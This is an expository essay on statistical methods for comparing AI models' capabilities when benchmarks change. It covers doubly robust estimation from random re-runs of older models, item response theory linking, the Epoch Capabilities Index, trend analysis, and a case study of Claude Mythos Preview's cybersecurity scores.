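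The average error matters as well as the spread. If the 20 errors averaged +6 points, the new items would probably be easier than their features suggest, or the new test conditions more favorable. If these errors came from the same change of test as the real comparison, the evaluator could subtract 6 points from the lead, as with a bridging run, and account for the uncertainty in that correction. But if they came from an earlier revision, the evaluator would have no good reason to expect the next revision to shift scores by the same amount in the same direction.

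All models in one revision attempt the same new items, so they share any error those items cause. If ten models each went through two revisions, the evaluator would have 20 errors but only two observations of the shared error. Errors within a revision could differ little between models even if both revisions caused large shared errors. The evaluator should therefore report the errors separately for each revision and be wary of a narrow interval based on only two or three revisions.

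### When the next change is unlike the last

Even a long record of small errors covers only changes that have already happened. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions tested how well they could predict each half-year's models from the previous half-year's. Their method depends on a similar assumption, that what held for past models will hold for the next ones. However, it is not doubly robust, and it predicts new models instead of an older model's scores on new items.

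The researchers started with easy items that the three best earlier models had all solved. They gave a language model two correct solutions to the same item, each from a different model, and asked it which came from the more capable one. They used comparisons among the earlier models, whose abilities were already known, to work out how to convert these verdicts into differences in ability. They could then predict how capable a newer model would be on harder items, using only its solutions to the easy ones.

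For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity was 0.26. Assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one gave an error of 1.37. The results for mathematics over a longer period were much less steady.

| Models released in | Error when assuming the earlier models' average | Error when comparing solutions |
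|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The method's results on the models of late 2024 gave good reason to trust it, but it greatly underestimated the first reasoning models in the study, which appeared in the next half-year and work through a problem at length before answering. The mean squared error on the late-2024 models was 0.11, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.33 units of ability, so nearly all errors should have been below about 0.7 units. The method placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. In the simplest form of item response theory, an error of that size is equivalent to predicting a pass rate of 5% to 11% on an item the model has an even chance of solving.

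The method still worked for the three non-reasoning models released in the same period, with a mean squared error of 0.24, compared with 6.20 for the five reasoning models. Removing the reasoning text before the comparison reduced the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably not the only cause of their higher error. A simpler method, based on features such as solution length, did far worse. Its error in mathematics rose from 0.42 in late 2024 to 578 in early 2025.

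The researchers had estimated the uncertainty of their predictions by leaving out each earlier model in turn and predicting it from the others. An AI evaluator would use placebo errors in much the same way, with the same limitation. If none of the earlier models is a reasoning model, leaving them out one at a time cannot show how badly the method will predict one. More data of the same kind may not help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports at least two cases in which predictions became worse as the language model judged more items, probably because its mistakes were systematic.

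A doubly robust comparison is less exposed to this problem because the evaluator measures the new model directly and predicts only the older model's score. A new kind of model does not by itself make that prediction wrong, but it often leads evaluators to change the test. They may raise the token limit for a reasoning model, write much harder items or add tools that earlier models lacked. If the token limit stayed the same through every past revision, evaluators cannot use the errors from those revisions to estimate how much a higher limit would have helped the older model.

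It therefore makes sense to list what changed in each past revision beside the errors, and compare the list with the current change. If the new revision only adds familiar kinds of items, the past errors are a reasonable guide. If it also introduces something unprecedented, the evaluator needs a tipping-point analysis that allows for larger shifts than any seen before.

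## Running the older model again on a random sample

All the methods so far use old records to infer how the older model would perform today. If the older model is still available, the evaluator can measure this directly by running it on a random sample of the new items under today's test conditions. Even a small sample removes the need to assume comparability, because the new items that get an older-model score are chosen at random.

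Suppose the evaluator in the invented example draws 50 of the 400 new items at random, so that each has a 1 in 8 chance of selection. On average, the 50 items will resemble the other 350 in every respect, including aspects of difficulty that nobody recorded. The 50 runs would cost about $650 at about $13 each, the price in the evaluation of game-playing agents described earlier.

### Why the outcome model no longer has to be right

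The estimate of the older model's mean score on the new items is

m̂ = (1/400) Σ_all μ̂(Xᵢ) + (1/50) Σ_re-run [Yⱼ − μ̂(Xⱼ)],

where Yⱼ is the older model's fresh score on a re-run item. The first term is the mean prediction over all the new items, and the second is the mean prediction error over the 50 re-run ones.

In the case where new tools would raise the older model's mean from 42.5% to 52.5%, the estimate from old records missed the whole increase because the outcome model still predicted 42.5%. Suppose the random sample contains 12 easy and 38 hard items. The outcome model predicts 12 × 0.8 + 38 × 0.3 = 21 passes, but the older model passes 26. The mean error is 5/50, or 10 points. Adding this to the predicted 42.5% gives an estimate of 52.5%, so the new model's lead is 7.5 points. A real sample would rarely give exactly the true figure, but the method is right on average.

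To see why, let πⱼ be the probability of drawing item j. The general form of the second term is (1/400) Σ_re-run [Yⱼ − μ̂(Xⱼ)] / πⱼ. The first term adds each item's prediction once. The second term subtracts it only when the item is drawn, but with weight 1/πⱼ, so it is also subtracted once on average. The predictions therefore cancel on average, and only the actual scores remain. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces this kind of weighting to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it for sample surveys in 1952.

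The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the outcome model's error times the error in the weights, averaged over the new items. Here the evaluator sets the weights, so their error is zero and so is the bias. This requires that every item have a known chance of selection above zero, and that the outcome model predicting an item's score was not fitted to that score. An outcome model fitted to the old records before the draw meets the second requirement, and one that also uses the re-runs can meet it through cross-fitting. The analyst may also use the new model's score on each item as a predictor.

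Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this result in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, for social scientists who have a language model label every document and experts label a random sample. They tested the correction on sets of about 500 texts, with expert labels for 100 texts in each set. On a toxicity task, the language model's labels were right only 56.6% of the time, and the share of toxic texts estimated from those labels alone was off by 34.8 percentage points. After the correction, the average error rounded to 0.0 percentage points, and 94.8% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true share.

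The improvement in precision was much smaller. On the same task, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the 100 expert labels alone. On a misinformation task, where the language model was right 77.6% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3. The estimate is trustworthy because the sample is random, and the predictions make it somewhat more precise.

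### How precise a small re-run is

If the tools in the invented example had not changed, a plain average of the 50 fresh scores would have a standard error of 6.5 points, and a good outcome model would reduce it to 5.9. Both figures are for the older model's score on one pass through the 400 items, so they account for the 50 scores that the evaluator already has.

| Items re-run (invented data) | Standard error, plain average | Standard error, good outcome model |
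|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |

The outcome model helps so little because the easy-or-hard label explains only 19% of the variation in the older model's scores. If the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.8 instead of 0.44, the standard error with 50 re-runs would fall to 3.9 points.

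Writing more new items would not help. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of a similar estimator as the sum of two parts. One part shrinks as more items have only a prediction, and the other shrinks as more items have a trusted score. With 10,000 new items but only 50 re-runs, the standard error would still be about 6.3 points.

A bad outcome model cannot bias the estimate, but it can make it noisier. If the outcome model's predictions were swapped, with 30% for easy items and 80% for hard ones, the standard error would be 8.2 points, which is worse than with no outcome model. Multiplying every prediction in both terms by a factor λ can prevent this. A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 gives the plain average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that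 a well-chosen λ makes its variance no larger than that of the plain average.

### Fifty fresh scores or a thousand old ones

Using only the 1,000 old records, the evaluator can estimate the older model's score on one pass through the 400 items with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Estimating the same score as precisely from re-runs would take about 125 of them. But this standard error includes only sampling noise. If the old records are also biased by more than about 5 points, 50 re-runs with a good outcome model are more accurate on average, and the evaluator usually does not know how large the bias is.

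METR re-ran older models on its whole revised suite instead of a sample, and this changed the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in the old records and 3.5 minutes on the revised suite, where GPT-5 reached 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is therefore about 40 times GPT-4's using the old record and about 61 times using the re-run. The size of this change is uncertain because the interval for GPT-4's new figure runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to noise.

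A sample of 50 re-runs is too small to justify going back to the old records whenever the two do not differ significantly. In the changed-tools example, the records are wrong by 10 points, and a significance test would detect the error at best about a third of the time.

A better way to use both estimates is to average them, giving more weight to the more accurate one. In the invented placebo tests, the errors of the records-based baseline had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, including bias that varied between models. If that is a fair guide, the best average gives the records 56% of the weight and has a standard error of about 3.9 points. But this average again depends on an assumption about the bias. If the tools had shifted the older model's score by 10 points, the average would be off by 5.6 points. I would report the re-run estimate first and the average second.

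### Predicting a score from 50 items

The largest test of this estimator on AI models was on a related problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with item-level scores for at least 84 models. They gave each method all the scores of some models and at most 50 scores from each of the others, then measured how far its estimates were from the true averages.

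Their AIPW estimator is the formula above, rearranged. For each model, they fitted a ridge regression that predicts its score on an item from other models' scores on that item. They fitted it to the same 50 items they used for the correction, so the estimate is not exactly unbiased, though it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

They ran the comparison in two ways. In the first, they chose the fully scored models at random, so these were similar to the models to predict. In the second, the fully scored models were the weakest half and the models to predict were the strongest 30%.

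| Method, with 50 items per model | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| AIPW | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Regression from the sample to the full score | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |

The regressions did best on similar models and failed badly on stronger ones, because they don't correct wrong predictions. AIPW was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage was smaller for stronger models, and with 200 items it almost disappeared.

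Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain average with twice as many items beats every other method, even among similar models, but their average errors do not fully support this. The best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 with 100. The conclusion is about right for AIPW. With 50 items, AIPW matched a plain average of 100 for similar models and did worse for stronger models, with an error of 4.0 points against 3.1. An evaluator who can easily re-run the older model on 100 items has little reason to spend weeks improving an outcome model.

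*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* reports that prediction fails at the frontier, where evaluators most need it. This applies only partly to a comparison with an older model, because the evaluator does not have to predict the new model's score. But the paper's finding that prediction works better between similar models still applies. If only the newest models have attempted the new items, their scores may be a poor guide to which items the older model would pass. Scores from models of the older model's generation would probably help more.

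### Choosing the items instead of drawing them evenly

Items can have different chances of selection. Factorized Active Querying, the method in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, uses past results to describe each model and each question by a short list of numbers. It predicts a model's chance of answering a question correctly from how well the two lists match. It then draws one question at a time, favouring those whose result is hard to predict. Early on, it also favours questions that reveal most about the model's strengths. After each answer, it updates its predictions and the selection probabilities.

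Each draw gives its own estimate of the model's accuracy on all N questions,

φ = mean prediction + (z − p̂) / (N q),

where z is the result, p̂ the prediction for that question and q the probability of drawing it. The final estimate is the average of these. Every φ is unbiased given what came before, so changing the probabilities along the way does no harm as long as the analyst records them. The method also spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all the questions, so that no question has almost no chance of selection.

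The researchers took 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using the older half as historical data and the newer half as a test. On one set of 12,000 questions, 1,500 selected questions gave an interval for a model's accuracy as narrow as about 7,500 questions drawn uniformly at random. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Coverage fell short by less than one percentage point at the smallest question budgets, and it did not get worse for newer models.

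An evaluator with freshly written items should not expect a fivefold gain, because that gain relied on thousands of models having already answered the same questions. In a more relevant test, on a question set with no past results, the researchers estimated each question's numbers from similarly worded questions in another set, and the gain was at most 1.32-fold. The good outcome model in the invented example gives a similar gain, making 50 re-runs worth about 62. The main experiments also used budgets of more than 200 questions, so they provide little evidence about intervals computed from 50 questions.

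*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) combines predicted scores with the same kind of correction to find the best of several models on a fixed budget. An evaluator could use this method to find the strongest competitor among older models before re-running it on more items.

### What the old records still contribute

A random re-run changes how the old records are used. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* describes this change for a related case, in which users choose a language model and then rate its answer. A user who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and rate it generously, so average ratings in the logs are a biased guide to which model is better.

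The researchers add two other sources of data. One is a small experiment that assigns models at random, and the other is a simulator that runs each model again on stored requests. They prove that these two are enough:

1. Random assignment breaks the link between users' tastes and the model they get. The experiment therefore shows what rating a given answer to a given request would receive on average.
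2. The simulator shows which answers each model would give to each request.
3. Averaging the expected ratings over those answers gives the model's value.

The proof does not use the logs. They can make the estimates less noisy, but no amount of log data can replace the experiment. The proof requires the experiment to cover the kinds of answer the simulator produces. It also requires a single exchange in which the answer depends only on the stored request, which excludes most agent evaluations.

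Historical records correspond to the logs, and a random re-run serves as both the experiment and the simulator. The records are then used only to improve the predictions, so a change of grader or a hidden difference between the items makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. If the older model is not run again, the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the comparability condition holds.

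In a test on news summaries with 2,000 log entries, the best method that used the logs led to better model choices than using the experiment alone when there were 20 randomized ratings. With 200 ratings, using the experiment alone was slightly better. The doubly robust correction sometimes made results worse. When the researchers estimated each model's average rating from the experiment alone, the correction raised the typical error from 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because it was based on too few ratings. An evaluator who divides 50 re-runs among five older models could have the same problem. The researchers built both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored answers, so the point at which old data stops helping could be quite different in practice.

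### Designing the re-run

The sample size needed depends on the lead the evaluator wants to detect. If the true lead is 17.5 points, 50 re-runs with a good outcome model give about an 85% chance of finding a significant lead. If it is 7.5 points, as in the changed-tools example, the evaluator needs about 170 re-runs for an 80% chance. These figures apply only to the 400 items. For a claim about similar items in general, the standard error with 50 re-runs rises from 5.9 to about 6.7 points, because the 400 items are themselves a sample.

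It is usually better to run more items, from many task families, than to repeat items or add variants of the same task.

Stratifying means sampling separately from each kind of item. Taking 12 of the 100 easy items and 38 of the 300 hard ones gives a standard error of 5.9 points without an outcome model, because the sample can't include too many easy items by chance. Stratifying is simpler than fitting a model, and the evaluator can do both when other useful features are available.

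The evaluator can also use re-runs to fill a gap in the records. In the version of the example where 100 of the 500 items are browser items with no old records, the older model's mean on all 500 could lie anywhere in a range 20 points wide. Running the older model on 50 randomly chosen browser items would replace that range with an estimate, to which the browser items would contribute a standard error of about 1 point. The other 400 items would still depend on the old records, so this works best when the test conditions have not changed.

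Measuring rare safety failures requires a different sampling design. In the invented safety test, the older model's predicted failure rate was 0.78%. Fifty random re-runs would contain no failures about two times in three, and finding none would still be compatible with a rate of almost 6%. The evaluator can sample more heavily from scenarios that seem likely to cause failures, provided every scenario keeps a reasonable chance of selection. A failure in a scenario with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 failures, so that one run could decide the comparison.

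Sometimes running the older model is cheap but grading its answers is expensive. The evaluator can then run it on all 400 items, have an AI judge grade every answer, and have experts grade a random sample. The judge's grades replace the outcome model's predictions and will usually be much more accurate, because they are based on the actual answers. Egami and colleagues point out that the method is sensitive to errors in the experts' grades. The experts must therefore grade the older model by the same standard as the new one.

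A random sample stays random only if the evaluator completes all of it. If 10 of the 50 runs crash and the evaluator replaces those items with ones that work, the sample will favour items that suit the older model's software. The evaluator should handle crashes by the same rule as for the new model.

### If the older model has changed

The developer may have updated the older model under the same name, added filters, or compressed it to make it cheaper to run. If so, the re-run measures the current version, which helps in deciding whether to replace it but doesn't support a claim about progress since its release.

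To check for a change, the evaluator can run the current version on a random sample of old items under the old test conditions and compare the results with the stored scores. Some individual results will differ even if nothing has changed. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* cites evidence that scores vary between runs even when the evaluator turns off deliberate randomness and fixes the random seed. The evaluator should therefore compare pass rates. If 15 of 100 results change, 8 in one direction and 7 in the other, the pass rate has moved by 1 point with a standard error of about 4. This would rule out a large change but not one of 5 points.

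If the old software no longer works, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the new test conditions, and the evaluator cannot separate the two using the scores alone. The evaluator then has to ask the developer what changed, and should report that the comparison is with the version currently in service.

### What to store now

Evaluators can make later comparisons much easier by deciding today what to keep.

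| What to store | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Every item, its features and its score on each attempt | Fitting outcome models, calculating weights and grouping related items |
| Full transcripts, including crashed and timed-out runs | Regrading old answers and applying a different time or token limit |
| Tools, prompts, budgets and number of attempts | Seeing which test conditions have changed |
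| The grader's version and instructions, and the answer key | Separating a change of grader from a change of model |
| Rejected draft items and the results used to filter them | Correcting for selection |
| Task environments with exact software versions | Bridging runs with a third model |
| The model's exact version, and its weights if the evaluator has them | Running it again on a random sample |

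The records need to include at least item-level scores, because an average cannot be reweighted. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should routinely publish these scores, mainly so that others can check whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items in a single format, to show that this is feasible.

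IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a common format for recording who produced a result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the scores. A tool converts results from three widely used evaluation harnesses into this format. Contributors may leave fields blank and omit outputs for individual prompts. This makes it easier to contribute, but a record without item-level results is of little use for the methods described here.

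Access to the older model is the hardest thing to preserve, and outside evaluators cannot preserve it on their own. When a developer announces a retirement date, evaluators can run the model on any new items that are ready, as METR did with two models before their withdrawal. After that date, a developer that still has the weights could run a sample of 50 items on request. The outside evaluator would choose the items at random and grade the answers.

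## Linking models through shared benchmarks and trends

Often the only record of an older model is a total score, such as one percentage in a system card, so we cannot use the item-level methods. If the new model was evaluated on a different test, we can still compare the two models by linking the tests, which means using the scores of other models evaluated on both to estimate how much harder one test is than the other.

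Suppose that in the invented example only the totals survive: 70% for the older model on the old set and 60% for the new model on the new set. A third model has taken both sets, scoring 60% on the old one and 32.5% on the new one. We can apply the simplest form of item response theory to whole tests instead of items:

1. In log-odds, the third model's scores are 0.41 and −0.73, so the new set is 1.14 units harder.
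2. The older model's 70% is 0.85 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.14 gives −0.29, a predicted score of 43% on the new set.
3. The new model's lead is therefore about 17 points, or 0.7 units of ability.

This is very close to the 17.5 points we found from item-level scores, but only because the third model, which passes 70% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, resembles the older one. A model that passes 65% of easy items and 40% of hard ones would also score 60% on the old set, but 46% on the new one. Using that model as the link would put the older model's predicted score at 57% and the new model's lead at only 3 points. We can't tell from the total scores alone which link to trust.

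If the third model took each test under the conditions in use at the time, the 1.14 units also include the effect of any change in tools or grading. As with a bridging run, the comparison then assumes that the change affected the older model equally.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

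score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b a slope that shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models need not share a benchmark, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. Models with three or fewer benchmarks add little to such chains, so the researchers left them out.

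The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Only differences between models are meaningful, and their unit depends on that choice.

The formula fits fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. It is less reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty. An evaluator who links models through a new, very hard test has the same problem, because it is hard to tell from a near-zero score how far below the test's level a model is.

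Differences in test conditions are a larger concern. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but the scores from outside sources generally came from scaffolds that differed between models. Where a model had several results under different settings, the researchers used the highest. The formula has no term for test conditions, so a better scaffold raises a model's estimated capability. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimates. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding data.

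Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by an estimated 0.55 units a year as of late 2025 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same formula with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI sets the ECI scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

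A one-point lead on the index corresponds to a larger score difference on some benchmarks than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, are equally difficult on this scale but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Around the middle of their range, a six-point lead on the index corresponds to about 30 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 12 on WeirdML.

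Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.55 units in the Rosetta Stone paper, which uses a different scale.

### One new model against a trend

Linking also lets an evaluator test whether a new model is ahead of the trend set by its predecessors. The doubly robust estimator no longer works here, because the units are whole models and only one of them is new. The propensity score would be the probability that a model with given features is the new one. We cannot estimate that from a single case, and the most important feature, the release date, separates the new model from all the others. Because the release dates do not overlap, no weighting of the earlier models can make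 them resemble the new one.

With only one new model, we also cannot average out the ordinary variation between models, whereas among 400 new items the unusually easy and unusually hard ones largely cancel out. The model's departure from the trend could therefore be a real jump or just that variation.

The evaluator fits a line to the earlier models, extends it to the new model's release date to get a prediction with an interval, and checks whether the new model is further from the line than models usually are. Suppose a model is 0.25 units above a trend that rises 0.55 units a year. It is 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45 years ahead of the trend, or about five and a half months. But if models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.15 units, about 95% of them fall within 0.29 units of it, so this lead is within the usual range.

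That calculation treats the trend as exact. If we estimate it from n earlier models, the standard error of the prediction is

s √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where s is the scatter, t the new model's release date, and t̄ the average of the earlier dates tᵢ. With 13 earlier models spread evenly over two years and a new one released three months after the last, this gives 0.18 units. The 95% interval is then 0.39 units either way, or about eight and a half months. More earlier models would shrink the second and third terms under the root, but the 1 would remain, because it represents the scatter of the new model itself.

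Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September trend gives 168.0 points for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, but just inside the interval's upper limit. That limit rises by about 0.3 points a week, so the same score a few weeks earlier would have fallen outside the interval.

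Updating the index can also move a model across such a line. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An evaluator should take the new model's score and the trend from the same version of the index.

The choice of trend matters even more. If we extend the line for non-reasoning models to November 2026, it reaches only about 146 points, and Fable 5.2 looks more than four years ahead. Nobody would use that line today, but it was the only one available in early September 2024. Researchers also do not fully agree on when progress sped up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models.

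Changes of trend are hard to detect reliably. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data. When the speed of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the speed stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities

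In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in cyber skills. To check that claim, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released later that month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

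Some commentators saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because several early results came from a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks available at first, so the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones.

Most of the benchmarks counted a single attempt, but one counted success in any of eight attempts and another in any of sixteen. This is not a problem if every model on a benchmark gets the same number of attempts, because a more generous rule only makes that benchmark easier on the common scale. Changing the rules within a benchmark is a more serious problem. OpenAI rebuilt the set-up for its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI kept the results from before and after separate. This prevents the effect of the new set-up from being mistaken for progress,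 but those challenges no longer link the older models to the newer ones.

The evidence for a jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses is fairly strong, because the interval excludes zero and Anthropic's own tests on real software support it. But two models above the trend line in the same month could also mean that the trend had become steeper. The result also depends on what the trend holds fixed. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is not a break in the trend once we allow for developers' renewed ability to build larger models. A model can be more capable than the trend predicts for its release date and still be about as capable as its size would predict.

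The evidence on finding new vulnerabilities is much weaker, because there was no good benchmark for linking Mythos Preview to earlier models. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to companies that searched for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget, but nobody tested this. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

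### Time horizons and the choice of scale

METR's time horizons also place models on one scale, using human working time as the unit, which is much easier to interpret than a point on an index. For models measured on both scales, Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A steady rise in capability therefore corresponds to a time horizon that keeps doubling.

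A doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The standard method assumes that

log-odds of success = α_j − β log₂(t),

where α_j is the ability of model j and t the time a person needs. Each doubling of t then makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but never falls. All the models share the same curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

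The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard ones did. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes it risky to treat equal multiples of the time horizon as equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

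Giving a lead in months instead of points or multiples only partly removes the dependence on scale. If a new model is no better than the best earlier one, the evaluator can look up when the trend reached its level, and the answer is the same on any scale that keeps the models in order. But a model ahead of the trend is usually beyond all the earlier data, so the evaluator has to extend the trend, and a straight line on one scale may be a curve on another. It makes sense to repeat the comparison on both scales to check whether the lead remains.

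### Drift in the linking benchmarks

Linking also assumes that the shared benchmarks measure old and new models in the same way. Suppose some questions from a linking benchmark with a slope of 1 leaked into a new model's training data, and the model scores 80% instead of the 70% it would have scored without the leak. In log-odds, its score rises from 0.85 to 1.39. If this benchmark were the only link, the estimate of the model's capability would be 0.54 units too high, which is about a year of progress at the Rosetta Stone rate.

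We can test for such drift by comparing older and newer models of the same overall capability. If the newer models consistently do better on one benchmark than their other results suggest, that benchmark no longer measures capability in the same way for both groups. Educational testers use this kind of test to find exam questions that favour one group of students.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) links models through shared benchmarks to build a price index for AI services. The index measures how fast prices fall for a given level of capability, so it needs a capability scale that covers several generations of models. Zhu built this scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models, using ten benchmarks as anchors to connect the generations. Each anchor had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated the later models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties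 and slopes fixed while placing everything else on the scale, so any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test showed drift of the kind that leaked questions would cause. Test conditions may also have contributed, because developers reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the others. Removing the six anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices under two of the three statistical treatments. The yearly fall, measured in logarithms, shrank by 0.40 under one and 0.51 under the other, which are large changes compared with the main estimate of 0.51. Under the third treatment, the change was 0.17, with an interval that included zero.

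A scale can therefore put models in the right order and still get the distances between them badly wrong. We need only the order to say that one model is better than another, but a claim that a model is seven months ahead of the trend depends on the distances, so a high rank correlation is not enough to support it. An evaluator should recalculate the lead without the suspect benchmarks.

### One number for many abilities

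A common objection is that no single number can represent what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken. Lee found a similar split among newer models. GPT-6 Astra outscored Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

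The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI and time horizons show essentially the same picture on different vertical axes, and that neither really measures capability. It compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing between scores comes from the statistical model's assumptions. It also points out that benchmarks depend partly on the models they measure, since people write new benchmarks with current models in mind.

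Epoch AI replies that results on different benchmarks are closely correlated. In its analysis, the median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If abilities were largely separate, the correlation across categories should be much lower. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

This is a good reason to trust the index when comparing models several years apart, but a weaker reason when comparing close rivals. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which produces high correlations even if models of the same generation have quite different strengths. A different choice of benchmarks could easily reverse a two-point lead like GPT-6 Astra's. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested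 six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

### When to use linking

Linking and item-level estimation suit different questions.

| Question | Linking total scores | Item-level estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model more capable than one from several years ago? | Good, even if no single test suits both | Poor if the items hardly overlap |
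| Is a model ahead of the trend? | Possible, with a wide interval | Does not answer this by itself |
| How much better is it on this particular test? | Rough, and depends on the linking models | Better, if the three conditions hold |
| Is it better at one kind of task? | Needs several benchmarks of that kind | Possible with enough old items of that kind |
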